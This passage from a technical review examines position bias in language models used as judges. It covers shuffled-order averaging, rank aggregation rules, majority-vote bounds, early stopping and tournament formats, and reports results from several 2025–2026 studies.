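With a step of ten, each search takes nine windows of twenty calls, or 180 calls in total. The calls within a window can run in parallel, but each window has to wait for the one before it. According to Qiao and colleagues, this extra computation makes methods that combine several runs difficult to use in real-time or large-scale systems.

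Shuffling inside the windows doesn't make the whole procedure independent of the starting order. Tang and colleagues tested this by reversing the BM25 lists. These are the scores for 2019:

| Judge and method | One run, search order | One run, reversed | Twenty shuffles, search order | Twenty shuffles, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one list of 20 | 61.0 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4, one list of 20 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
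| GPT-3.5, windows over 100 | 68.0 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4, windows over 100 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 69.6 |

When all the passages fit into one prompt, the starting order has little influence after shuffling. When the judge ranks them in windows instead, reversing the list still lowers GPT-3.5's score by about 13 points and GPT-4's by about 6, nearly as much as without shuffling. Shuffling changes the order in which the judge reads the passages in a window, but not which passages share the window. In a reversed list, the best passages start at the back and have to rank high in one window after another to reach the front.

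A developer could instead shuffle the whole list before each run of the windows and combine the final rankings. The combined ranking would no longer favour any starting order, but it would lose the information in the search system's order.

Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Training with Memory*, deliberately keep some of the information in the candidates' order. Their system generates several database queries for one question, runs them and groups those that return the same result. Larger groups come first in the prompt, because a result that many queries agree on is more likely to be right. The system shuffles the queries only within each group. This is a reasonable compromise when the order contains real evidence, but the judge's position bias adds to any advantage the larger groups already have.

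### A full ranking or only a winner

Best-of-n selection needs only the top candidate, which is easier to find than the full ranking. With twenty candidates, the majority must order all 190 pairs correctly to recover the full ranking, but only the 19 pairs that include the best candidate to put it first. The most suitable rule for combining the rankings can also differ between the two tasks.

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, study this difference with a simple model of noisy votes. Each voter compares every pair of candidates and orders each pair correctly with probability p, starting again if the answers form a cycle. The probability that a voter produces a given ranking is then proportional to xᵈ, where d is the ranking's Kendall tau distance from the true ranking and x = (1 − p)/p. If all true rankings are equally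 likely before any votes are seen, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking for any p above one half.

The candidate at the top of that ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. A candidate's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings in which it comes first. In the example with five runs, the two rankings that begin with A have total distances of 4 and 9, and the two that begin with B have total distances of 5 and 6. The chance that A is best is therefore proportional to x⁴ + x⁹, and the chance that B is best is proportional to x⁵ + x⁶.

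| Accuracy on each pair (p) | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% | 31% | under 1% |
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |

A > B > C is the most likely ranking in both rows. When the judge is accurate, this ranking is likely enough to make A the choice. When the judge is noisy, the two rankings that begin with B are together more likely than the two that begin with A. The choice switches from A to B when accuracy drops below about 59%.

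The same pattern holds in general. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with enough noise, the candidate most likely to be best is always a Borda winner. Elkind and Shah explain in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that with very little noise, this candidate comes first in a Kemeny ranking. In simulations with ten candidates, ten votes and p = 0.55, Borda counting found the best candidate much more often than Kemeny and came very close to the best possible result. Its lead over Kemeny was smaller at p = 0.6.

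These accuracy levels are low for a language model. With ten candidates, p = 0.55 produces rankings whose Kendall correlation with the truth averages 0.27, about what Llama-2-70B achieved on arithmetic. GPT-4's score of 83.5 on the same task corresponds to p = 0.76. Borda counting should therefore help most with weak judges or with candidates that are very hard to tell apart. The model assumes that every pair is equally difficult and that the judge has no lasting bias towards any candidate, so we can't use it to determine which rule is better for a real judge.

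If the judge names only a winner in each run, the developer can count only first places, which can be misleading. Young gives an example from Borda with 21 voters, in which candidate a comes first 8 times, b 7 times and c 6 times. But c beats each of the others by 13 votes to 8, and a loses to both. A judge could produce the same pattern if position decided which of two flawed answers came first while a sound answer usually came second. The developer can detect this by asking for a full ranking in every run. Huang and colleagues combine the judge's average score for each answer with Borda points and first places, giving most weight to the average score.

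The runs can also show when the top two candidates are too close to separate. Jeong and colleagues sort candidates by their average rank over K runs, which gives the same order as Borda counting. For the top two, a and b, they calculate how many places a is ahead of b in each run, which is negative when b is ahead. If these differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, they compute

t = d̄ / (s/√K)

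and use Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for small samples, to convert t into a confidence that a really is ahead. If the confidence is below 95%, they declare a tie, and a separate pointwise judge can then score the tied candidates.

In the example with five runs, B has an average rank of 1.6 and A has 1.8. B is one place behind A in three runs and two places ahead in the other two, so d̄ is 0.2, s is 1.64 and t is 0.27. The confidence that B is ahead is only 60%. Kemeny and Borda disagree on the winner, but under this rule the pointwise judge would choose between A and B.

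## How much does averaging over orders help current judges, and how many orders are enough?

In the most direct test so far, averaging over shuffled orders raised the accuracy of two commercial judges by a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues published the method, a version of permutation self-consistency called PCFJudge, in March 2026. It picks the most factually reliable of four answers. They tested it on 300 questions from the factuality part of RewardBench 2 and compared it with a single pass using the same prompt, which tells the judge to watch for major factual errors and unsupported detail.

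| Judge | One order | Seven orders | Questions improved | Questions worsened | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00% | 91.33% | 21 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33% | 89.67% | 17 | 7 | 0.064 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if averaging were equally likely to help and to hurt. The gain is clear for GPT-5.4, but for Claude it could be luck.

These results took 21 calls per question. To reduce noise, Huang and colleagues ran the seven orders three times and averaged the scores before picking a winner. They also logged one run in full, which shows how well seven calls work and includes the most important control, in which the judge sees the same order every time.

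| Judge and orders | One call | Three calls | Five calls | Seven calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, same order | 86.00% | 86.67% | 85.67% | 86.00% |
| GPT-5.4, different orders | 86.00% | 89.33% | 88.67% | 89.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same order | 86.33% | 86.00% | 87.00% | 86.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, different orders | 86.33% | 87.00% | 87.67% | 88.00% |

With seven calls, using different orders beat repeating the same order by ten questions for GPT-5.4 but only four for Claude, so extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. GPT-5.4 got its whole gain from the first three orders.

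### The combined score

In each call, the judge gives every answer a score from 0 to 100 and marks whether it is suitably cautious about what it doesn't know. PCFJudge then computes

C = 0.50 × s + 0.25 × B + 0.20 × v + 0.05 × u

where s is the answer's average score, B its Borda points rescaled to run from 0 to 100, v the percentage of calls in which it came first, and u the percentage in which the judge marked it as suitably cautious. The highest C wins. In this invented example, a polished answer has the higher average score, but a cautious one wins because it never ranks below second.

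| Answer | Ranks in seven calls | s | B | v | u | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 80 | 66.7 | 42.9 | 0 | 65.2 |
| Cautious | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 78 | 85.7 | 57.1 | 100 | 76.9 |

The exact weights hardly matter. Huang and colleagues tried eight sets of weights on the logged run, and accuracy stayed between 88.67% and 90.00% for GPT-5.4 and between 87.00% and 88.67% for Claude. Counting only first places gave 89.00% for GPT-5.4 and 88.33% for Claude. A developer whose judge returns only a winner can therefore use a plain vote.

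### Where averaging helps less

The gain from averaging over orders varies much more between tasks than between weightings. Frohmann and colleagues compared a single order with an average over ten orders for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt held at most four answers, so shuffling a longer list also changed which answers the model saw together.

| Test set | Answers per question | Right in some orders, wrong in others | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, ten orders |
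|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 66.1% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| PPE-MATH | 8 | 65.4% | 75.4% | 83.4% |
| PPE MMLU-Pro | 8 | 72.7% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 57.6% | 70.9% | 71.1% |

On more than half of the questions in every set, the judge was right in some orders and wrong in others. Averaging over orders corrects the judge on some of these questions, but makes it wrong on those where it favours a wrong answer in most orders. On RM-Bench, which contains deliberately misleading comparisons, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

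Averaging over orders also helps less when the judge's answers already change little with order. After training with the penalty for disagreement between orders, the same model averaged 71.9% over these four sets with one order and 73.7% with ten. Without that training, it went from 68.0% to 73.7%.

Jeong and colleagues found an even smaller benefit when a 30-billion-parameter model chose among eight database queries. A single listwise pass was right on 72.23% of questions. Shuffled orders alone scored the same, and adding a separate scorer for close calls raised accuracy to 72.62%, so the scorer seems to account for the gain.

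Averaging didn't make the choice of query very stable either. In a consistency test, two starting orders led to the same query 19% of the time with a single pass and 23% with fully shuffled orders. But a different query often gave the same answer, because the eight queries produced only about two different results on average.

### The majority-vote bound

Huang and colleagues justify averaging with Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to bound the error of a majority vote on the winner. Tang and colleagues applied the same inequality to pairs of candidates. Suppose the judge makes K independent calls, where K is odd, and picks the best candidate in each call with probability q, which is above one half. If S is the number of calls that pick the best candidate, the majority vote fails when S is at most K/2.

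To derive the bound, take x = q/(1 − q), which is greater than 1. The quantity x^(K/2 − S) is always positive, and it is at least 1 whenever the majority fails. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure. Because the calls are independent, that expected value is a product of K identical factors:

(q/√x + (1 − q)√x)ᴷ = (2√(q(1 − q)))ᴷ = (1 − 4(q − ½)²)^(K/2)

Since 1 − y is never greater than e⁻ʸ, this gives

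P(majority fails) ≤ e^(−2K(q − ½)²)

With q = 0.6 and K = 7, the bound is e^(−0.14), or 86.9%. The exact probability comes from adding up the binomial chances of zero, one, two or three correct calls:

0.2% + 1.7% + 7.7% + 19.4% = 29.0%

| Calls (q = 0.6) | Bound on failure | Exact probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 31.7% |
| 7 | 86.9% | 29.0% |
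| 21 | 65.7% | 17.4% |

A single call fails 40% of the time, so the bound for seven calls is useless for predicting the actual error. It shows only that the error shrinks exponentially as calls are added. The bound doesn't fall below 5% until 151 calls, although about 65 are enough to bring the actual error below 5%.

Even the exact figure is a low estimate for a list, because a candidate can win without a majority. If the judge picks the best of four candidates 60% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the three rivals, the best candidate gets the most votes in 88% of seven-call contests, counting ties as shared. That falls to 71% if the other choices all go to one rival.

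### Why seven orders are not seven opinions

Both calculations assume that q is the same for every question. In practice, a judge finds some questions easy and is reliably wrong on others. Suppose that it picks the best candidate in 90% of orders on five eighths of the questions, and in 10% of orders on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but a majority of seven is right on only 62.4% of the questions, not 71.0%. With 101 orders, the formula with q = 0.6 gives an error below 14%, but the actual error would be 37.5%, because adding orders makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard questions.

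A common way to express this loss is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example above, ρ is 0.625, so seven orders count as about 1.5 votes. As n grows, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 1.6.

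Hossain and colleagues measured ρ between different judges. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. One model's judgments across several orders probably share even more of their errors, but neither paper measured this. The formula describes how much an average varies, so it can't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

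### Rotations and smaller sets of orders

Rotating the candidates through every position cancels a simple position bias exactly, while random orders cancel it only approximately. Suppose first place adds ten points to a candidate's score. In a random order of four candidates, A and B each have a one-in-four chance of getting the bonus. Over K random orders, the difference between their average bonuses has a standard deviation of 10/√(2K) points, which is 3.5 points after four orders, 2.7 after seven and 2.2 after ten.

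The advantage of exact balance therefore fades as calls are added. When Xu and colleagues reordered the scores in their marking schemes, agreement with people did not clearly differ between ten balanced orders and ten random ones in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Balanced orders clearly beat a single fixed order in 8 of the 12, mostly for the most biased judges. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), rotation with a majority vote also raised the accuracy of models that answer questions about sound recordings.

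With four candidates, neither three nor seven orders can put every candidate in each position equally often. If the orders are ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, D is never first, so a judge that always picks the first candidate can't choose it. A fourth call, using DABC, would fix this. If only three calls are possible, randomizing the starting order at least leaves to chance which candidate is never first.

For sixteen candidates, a full rotation takes sixteen calls. A smaller set uses four, moving every candidate four places each time so that each one appears once in every quarter of the list. This largely cancels a gradual preference for the front or the back, but not a bonus for the first place, because only four of the sixteen candidates ever occupy it.

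### Stopping when the answer is settled

Vardasbi and colleagues at Spotify reduced the number of calls needed to compare pairs by making extra calls only for the difficult ones. Their method asks the judge about a pair in both orders. If one candidate has more votes, it wins. If the votes are tied, the method asks again in both orders, up to 24 calls in all.

Stopping at the first lead is fairly safe here, though it would normally be risky, because for nearly every pair the judge gave the same verdict in all twelve repetitions of at least one of the two orders. The exceptions made up 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This is probably because the judge's real preference and its position bias favor the same candidate in one order but conflict in the other, where the verdict may vary.

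For example, suppose a judge slightly prefers A but also favours the first slot. It always picks A when A comes first, and picks B in 80% of calls when B comes first. The votes stay level until the judge picks A in a call where B comes first. The method takes 9.3 calls on average. In 7% of cases the votes are still level after 24 calls, and the method returns a tie.

The tests covered 1,449 pairs of documents and about 3,400 pairs of answers, with three models that the paper does not name. The table shows the average number of calls per pair.

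| Method | Answers: model 1, 2, 3 | Documents: model 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each order once | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Stop at the first lead | 3.6, 3.3, 9.4 | 3.6, 3.1, 4.8 |
| Stop early using confidence | 2.7, 2.6, 4.7 | 2.7, 2.4, 2.9 |
| Fixed repetition | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |

Stopping at the first lead saved 81% of the calls on average and was as accurate as making all 24. The saving was only 61% for the third model on answers, where its position bias was strongest. Asking once in each order was clearly less accurate.

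The version that uses confidence saved 87% of calls and lost a little accuracy. It uses the judge's stated confidence to estimate how far apart the candidates are, and lowers the limit on calls accordingly. To learn the relation between confidence and distance, it first needs 24 calls on each pair in a 10% sample. That would bring the average over all pairs to at least 4.2 calls, so the reported averages don't seem to include all the calls. The method is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the learned relation on many later pairs.

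Vardasbi and colleagues suggest extending early stopping to lists using rotations, but they tested only pairs. A list has more candidates that can overtake an early leader, so stopping at the first lead would be less safe than with a pair.

### Picking one candidate at a time

In select-remove-reshuffle ranking, the judge picks the best candidate, the software removes it and shuffles the rest, and the judge picks again until none are left. Bito, Ren and He (2025) introduced the method in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, but mentioned the reshuffling only in a later description. They tested it with Llama 3.3 70B on lists of films and books. They measured consistency as the Kendall correlation between the rankings of a list and of the same list reversed, and recall as the share of a user's three favourites that reached the top five.

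| List | Consistency, single pass | Consistency, one at a time | Recall, single pass | Recall, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 films | 0.67 | 0.75 | 72% | 76% |
| 30 films | 0.47 | 0.69 | 43% | 50% |
| 10 books | 0.55 | 0.65 | 78% | 72% |
| 30 books | 0.47 | 0.65 | 53% | 44% |

Rankings became more consistent on both datasets, especially for long lists, but recall rose for films and fell for books. Picking one candidate per call takes K calls for a list of K candidates, and each call must wait for the one before it. For 25 candidates, Bito and colleagues count 25 calls, whereas averaging over three shuffled orders takes three calls that can run at the same time. Picking several candidates per call is faster but makes the rankings less consistent. On lists of 20 films, consistency fell from 0.72 with one pick per call to 0.61 with five.

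The method helps little with best-of-n selection. The judge picks the winner in the first call, after reading the whole list in a single order, just as it would in a single pass. The later calls only rank the remaining candidates.

Averaging can also fail to make the top of the list more consistent. When Bito and colleagues averaged three shuffled passes of Llama-3.2-3B over 25 films, the Kendall correlation between rankings rose from 0.54 to 0.69, but the overlap between the rankings' top fives stayed at about two thirds.

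### When to stop, and when to call a tie

For best-of-n selection, the first three orders give a good indication of whether more calls are worthwhile. Suppose that only two candidates have a real chance, and that before the first call every possible strength of the judge's preference p is equally likely. If one candidate wins all three calls, its rival can win a seven-call vote only by taking the remaining four. The probability of that is

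∫p³(1 − p)⁴ dp / ∫p³ dp = (1/280) / (1/4) = 1/70

or 1.4%. After a two-to-one split, the rival needs three of the last four calls, and the probability rises to 24%. More calls are therefore nearly pointless after a unanimous start but often useful after a split. This leads to a simple rule for four candidates, which follows from the arithmetic and has not been tried in an experiment:

1. Start from a random order and run three of its four rotations.
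2. If the same candidate wins all three, accept it.
3. If three different candidates win and each stood in the same place in the prompt, stop and report that the judge has no usable preference.
4. Otherwise run the fourth rotation, then new random orders, until a candidate has four votes or the judge has made seven calls.
5. If the score is 4–3, or if nobody has four votes, return a tie.

Step 3 detects a judge that is choosing by position. A judge picking positions at random would have only a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the same one three times.

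The next table compares the rule with always making seven calls, again for two serious contenders. To make the comparison fair, it lets a 4–3 result stand and leaves out step 3. "Wrong" means choosing the candidate that the judge favors less on average over all orders.

| Share of orders in which the judge picks its favourite | Wrong, always seven calls | Wrong, with the rule | Average calls with the rule |
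|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.0% | 29.3% | 5.2 |
| 75% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.6 |

Stopping early loses at most 0.3 percentage points here and saves between a quarter and half of the calls. A limit of seven is reasonable because closer contests quickly require too many calls. If a judge favours one candidate in 55% of orders, detecting this with 95% reliability would take well over 200 independent calls. Four candidates have only 24 orders, so a developer who needs the judge's average preference should run all of them.

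A 4–3 score should count as a tie because two equally liked candidates would produce it 55% of the time. If either candidate would be acceptable, the software can choose at random or, as Jeong and colleagues did, score the tied candidates separately. If a mistake would be serious, a person should decide. That person should see only the tied candidates, in a random order, because people have position biases too.

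*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule for models that answer the same question several times. The rule stops sampling early, uses the full budget or declines to answer, depending on how far the most common answer leads the second most common. On school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer samples than always taking eight, and declined 18.8% of the questions. On harder problems, it declined about half, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were right.

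A developer can use refusals to decide which cases to send to a person, but the rule identifies only the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. A unanimous vote over orders may also be wrong. GPT-5.4 still chose wrongly on 26 of the 300 factual questions after 21 calls on each. A reviewer who sees only the ties will miss errors that the model makes in every order, so some of the unanimous verdicts need checking too.

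## Do tournaments avoid order effects?

A tournament breaks a long list into comparisons of two candidates, and the judge can see each pair in both orders. But the tournament software still determines which candidates meet, when each one enters and which one the judge reads first. If it uses the list order to do this, that order can affect the winner even when the judge has no position bias.

### Five formats

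In winner-stays, the judge compares the first two candidates, then compares the winner with the third, and so on through the list. A knockout pairs the candidates and drops the loser of each match, so each round halves the field. In double elimination, a candidate drops out only after its second loss. A Swiss tournament drops nobody and pairs candidates who have the same number of wins so far, and the candidate with the best record after a few rounds wins. In a round robin, every candidate meets every other, and the one with the most wins is the winner.

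| Format | Matches for n candidates | Matches for eight | Steps that must run one after another, for eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-stays | n − 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Swiss | (n/2) × log₂ n, rounding the logarithm up | 12 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 | 14 or 15 | 6 or 7 |
| Round robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 1 |

Judging every match in both orders doubles the number of calls.

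With eight candidates, a Swiss tournament picks its winner the same way a knockout does. Four candidates are unbeaten after the first round and two after the second, and those two meet in the third. Seven of the twelve matches are between unbeaten candidates, and these seven determine the winner. The other five only rank the rest. This holds whenever the number of candidates is a power of two and every match has a winner.

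### Eight equal candidates

If all eight candidates are equally good, each should win 12.5% of the time. But in a winner-stays tournament, the last candidate has to win only one match, while the first has to win seven. If the judge decides each match by tossing a fair coin, the last candidate wins half the time and the first wins one time in 128. Likewise, when the wine tasters kept a current favourite, later wines had fewer comparisons to win.

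In an eight-candidate knockout, the winner has to win three matches, so if a fair coin decided each match, every candidate would have a 12.5% chance. Slot bias changes these odds if the software always shows the earlier-listed candidate first. If the judge picks the first slot 60% of the time, the first-listed candidate, who is in that slot every round, wins 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, while the last-listed candidate, who is always in the second slot, wins 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time.

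| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-stays, no slot bias | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Winner-stays, current winner shown first, 60% for first slot | 2.8% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Knockout, no slot bias | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Knockout, fixed slots, 60% for first slot | 21.6% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 6.4% |

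Winner-stays is also worse than a knockout at finding a candidate that is better than the rest. If one candidate beats each of the others in 80% of matches, it wins a knockout 51% of the time, wherever it starts in the list. In winner-stays, it wins 21% of the time if it enters first and 80% if it enters last, with an average of 42% across all positions. Both formats take seven matches, so the only advantage of winner-stays is that it is simple to program.

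A round robin matches every candidate against all the others, but the order in which each pair is shown still matters. Suppose there are eight equally good candidates, the one listed earlier is always shown first, and the judge picks the one shown first 60% of the time. The first candidate on the list then wins 4.2 of its seven matches on average, and the last wins 2.8.

Ties can also reintroduce order effects. In a round robin of four equal candidates, two or three share first place half the time. If the software breaks ties in favor of the candidate listed earlier, the first candidate on the list wins 41% of the time instead of 25%, even with an unbiased judge.

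### Schedules that follow the list

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats, including a round robin of this kind. Each prompt had about four answers, written by different models. In the round robin, the judge compared each pair once, without reasoning first, and chose one of five verdicts from "A much better" to "B much better". A clear win counted as 0.88 of a point and a tie as 0.5, and the answer with the highest average won.

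The software kept the answers in their listing order within each pair, so the first-listed answer always appeared first and the last-listed answer always appeared second. On prompts with four answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%, because the listing order was almost unrelated to quality.

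If the candidates were equal and every verdict were a simple win or loss, the same figures would result from DeepSeek picking the second slot in 67% of matches and Nemotron picking the first in 83%. The averages tied for first place in only 4–10% of prompts, so even a slight preference for one slot could decide between two answers that the judge otherwise found equal.

Gondara and colleagues measured the bias by having each judge compare 500 answers with a reference answer in both orders. They scored the verdicts from +2 (first slot much better) to −2 (second slot much better). Averaging the two verdicts cancels any preference for an answer, which changes sign when the answers swap slots, and leaves the slot bias. This bias was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-9B, and +0.89 for Nemotron.

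The judges also compared pairs of identical answers. DeepSeek called 95.8% of these pairs a tie, although it had a clear slot bias when the answers differed. An audit that used only identical answers would have missed most of DeepSeek's bias. Nemotron called only 42.3% of the pairs a tie.

The round robin did worse than scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100. The table shows how often each method picked an answer that GPT-4 had rated highest. A random choice would do so 35.7% of the time.

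| Judge | Scores from 0 to 100 | Round robin in listing order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.7% | 37.8% |

This doesn't show that scoring beats comparison in general, because the fixed slots handicapped the round robin. The reference is also another model's opinion.

The effect on training was much harder to see. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's choices to select training data for a small model, trained 66 versions of it and had four other models judge the results. Several selection methods clearly beat random selection, but no scoring format beat another under more than one of the four judges. DeepSeek had chosen largely different answers under different formats, which suggests that many different selections are good enough for training.

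The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points in win rate, so smaller ones may exist. It also used only DeepSeek's selections. Nemotron's selections, which followed position much more closely, might have produced a worse model. A user who receives a single answer does not benefit from the other good selections in a training set.

### A knockout judged in both orders

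Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, built a knockout with much more protection against slot bias. A model generates eight solutions to a problem, and a smaller model judges each match using five prompts. Each prompt covers one aspect, such as logical soundness or calculation errors, and the judge sees the two solutions in both orders. The solution that wins on more aspects goes through.

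The protection was necessary. The table shows how often the judge picked the first slot before any correction. A judge without slot bias would pick it 50% of the time.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2's solutions, judged by GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-8B's solutions, judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 49% | 35% | 68% |
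| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 48% | 33% | 54% |
| Finding a legal chess move | 49% | 35% | 46% |
| Finding the best chess move | 44% | 36% | 46% |

On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini favoured the solution shown second when comparing GPT-5.2's solutions, and the one shown first when comparing those of the much weaker Qwen3-8B. The judge and the task were the same, so the direction of the bias depended on the candidates. Yin and colleagues had also found that the bias depended on the candidates, but in their work good candidates gained from being first.

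Suppose a knockout judges each match once and always puts the earlier-listed solution in the first slot. If the first slot won 35% of matches between equally good solutions, the first-listed of eight such solutions would have a 4% chance of winning the tournament, and the last-listed would have a 28% chance.

Guan and Du then tested whether the bracket mattered by drawing five random brackets for every problem. With GPT-5.2's solutions, accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on AIME and from 36.6% to 40.9% on HMMT. They call this variation small compared with their method's advantage over others, but the worst HMMT bracket only equalled the best competing method's 36.6%. The bracket could also change which solution wins without changing accuracy, since many problems have several correct solutions among the eight.

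They also checked whether the judges' preferences were transitive: if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. This held in 89–98% of triples. But a judge that tossed a coin would reach 75%, because only two of the eight possible results of three matches form a cycle. A judge that always picked the first slot would score 100% if every match showed the candidates in the order they were listed.

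The comparison of formats used 300 chess problems in which the model had to complete the last move of a game legally. These are the results for GPT-5.2's solutions:

| Method | Accuracy | Problems right, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution, no selection | 57.33% | 172 |
| Knockout | 70.00% | 210 |
| Swiss | 70.33% | 211 |
| Double elimination | 72.33% | 217 |
| Full round robin | 75.67% | 227 |
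| At least one of the eight is correct | 80.00% | 240 |

The Swiss tournament and the knockout differ by one problem, as expected, because they pick their winner in the same way. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. But perfect selection would solve 68 more problems than a single solution does, and the knockout solved 38 more while the round robin solved 55 more. The round robin also beat all five random brackets, which scored between 68.7% and 71.3%.

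In these matches, the judges picked a correct solution over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. If only one of the eight solutions is correct, it has a 68% chance (0.879³) of winning a three-round knockout. Double elimination would raise this to 84% if matches were independent. The measured gain was only about two points, partly because many problems have more than one correct solution. Another likely reason is that a judge that wrongly prefers one solution to another will often repeat the mistake when it compares them again.

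Extra matches don't help consistently across tasks. For finding the best chess move, the knockout did slightly better than double elimination with GPT-5.2's solutions and slightly worse with Gemini's. Guan and Du ran the full round robin on only one task with one generator.

### Do current judges still have a slot bias?

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found no slot bias in five language models from 2026 used as judges. They showed each judge a preferred and a rejected answer to 439 user questions, then swapped the answers and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again without swapping.

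| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on repetition | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |

"No bias" here means no effect clearly larger than 5 points. Four of the five newer judges still had a small but statistically significant effect. If a 6-point difference entirely favoured the first slot, the judge would pick that slot in about 53% of matches. In a knockout of eight equal candidates with fixed slots, the first-listed candidate would then win 14.9% of the time and the last-listed 10.4%.

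Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight had a slot bias of 8 to 24 points, even though every prompt told them to ignore the order.

Other studies from 2026 report much stronger effects in some language models. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026), three models compared summaries of the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reanalysed verdicts from 18 judges on one dataset and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs.

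Different measures explain only part of the disagreement. On pairs where a judge picks the same candidate in both orders, it picks the first slot exactly half the time. A judge that picks the first slot with overall frequency r must therefore change its verdict after a swap in at least |1 − 2r| of the pairs. For GPT-5-mini judging GPT-5.2's solutions, that is at least 28–36%, provided that the published rates leave out verdicts of "no preference". The five newer judges changed only 4–15% of their verdicts after a swap, including changes due to chance.

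Differences between the models explain some of it. The most biased ones are mostly older or smaller, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is an earlier version of a model that showed little bias in the test by Lukassen and colleagues. Writing an explanation before the verdict may also reduce the bias, since the typed decision models don't write one and were more biased. But an explanation can't be enough on its own, because GPT-5-mini still favoured the second slot when Guan and Du told it to think out loud.

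How similar the candidates are probably matters as well. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was supposed to be clearly better, whereas the summaries were versions of the same content and the eight solutions in each knockout came from one model. Roy and colleagues likewise found that several large models from 2026 preferred the second slot when the two résumés were near-copies. The task and settings can also change the result a lot for a single model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second slot only slightly on summaries, but on answers to general instructions it did so strongly enough to distort the whole round robin.

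The low slot bias measured on clearly different answers is therefore a poor guide to best-of-n selection. A developer should measure slot bias on the system's own candidates.

### Random slots or both orders

The easiest remedy is to toss a coin before each match to decide which candidate the judge sees first. Any preference the judge has for the first or second slot then favours each candidate equally often, so eight equal candidates each win a knockout 12.5% of the time. With a single judge, judging each match in both orders often doesn't improve the choice.

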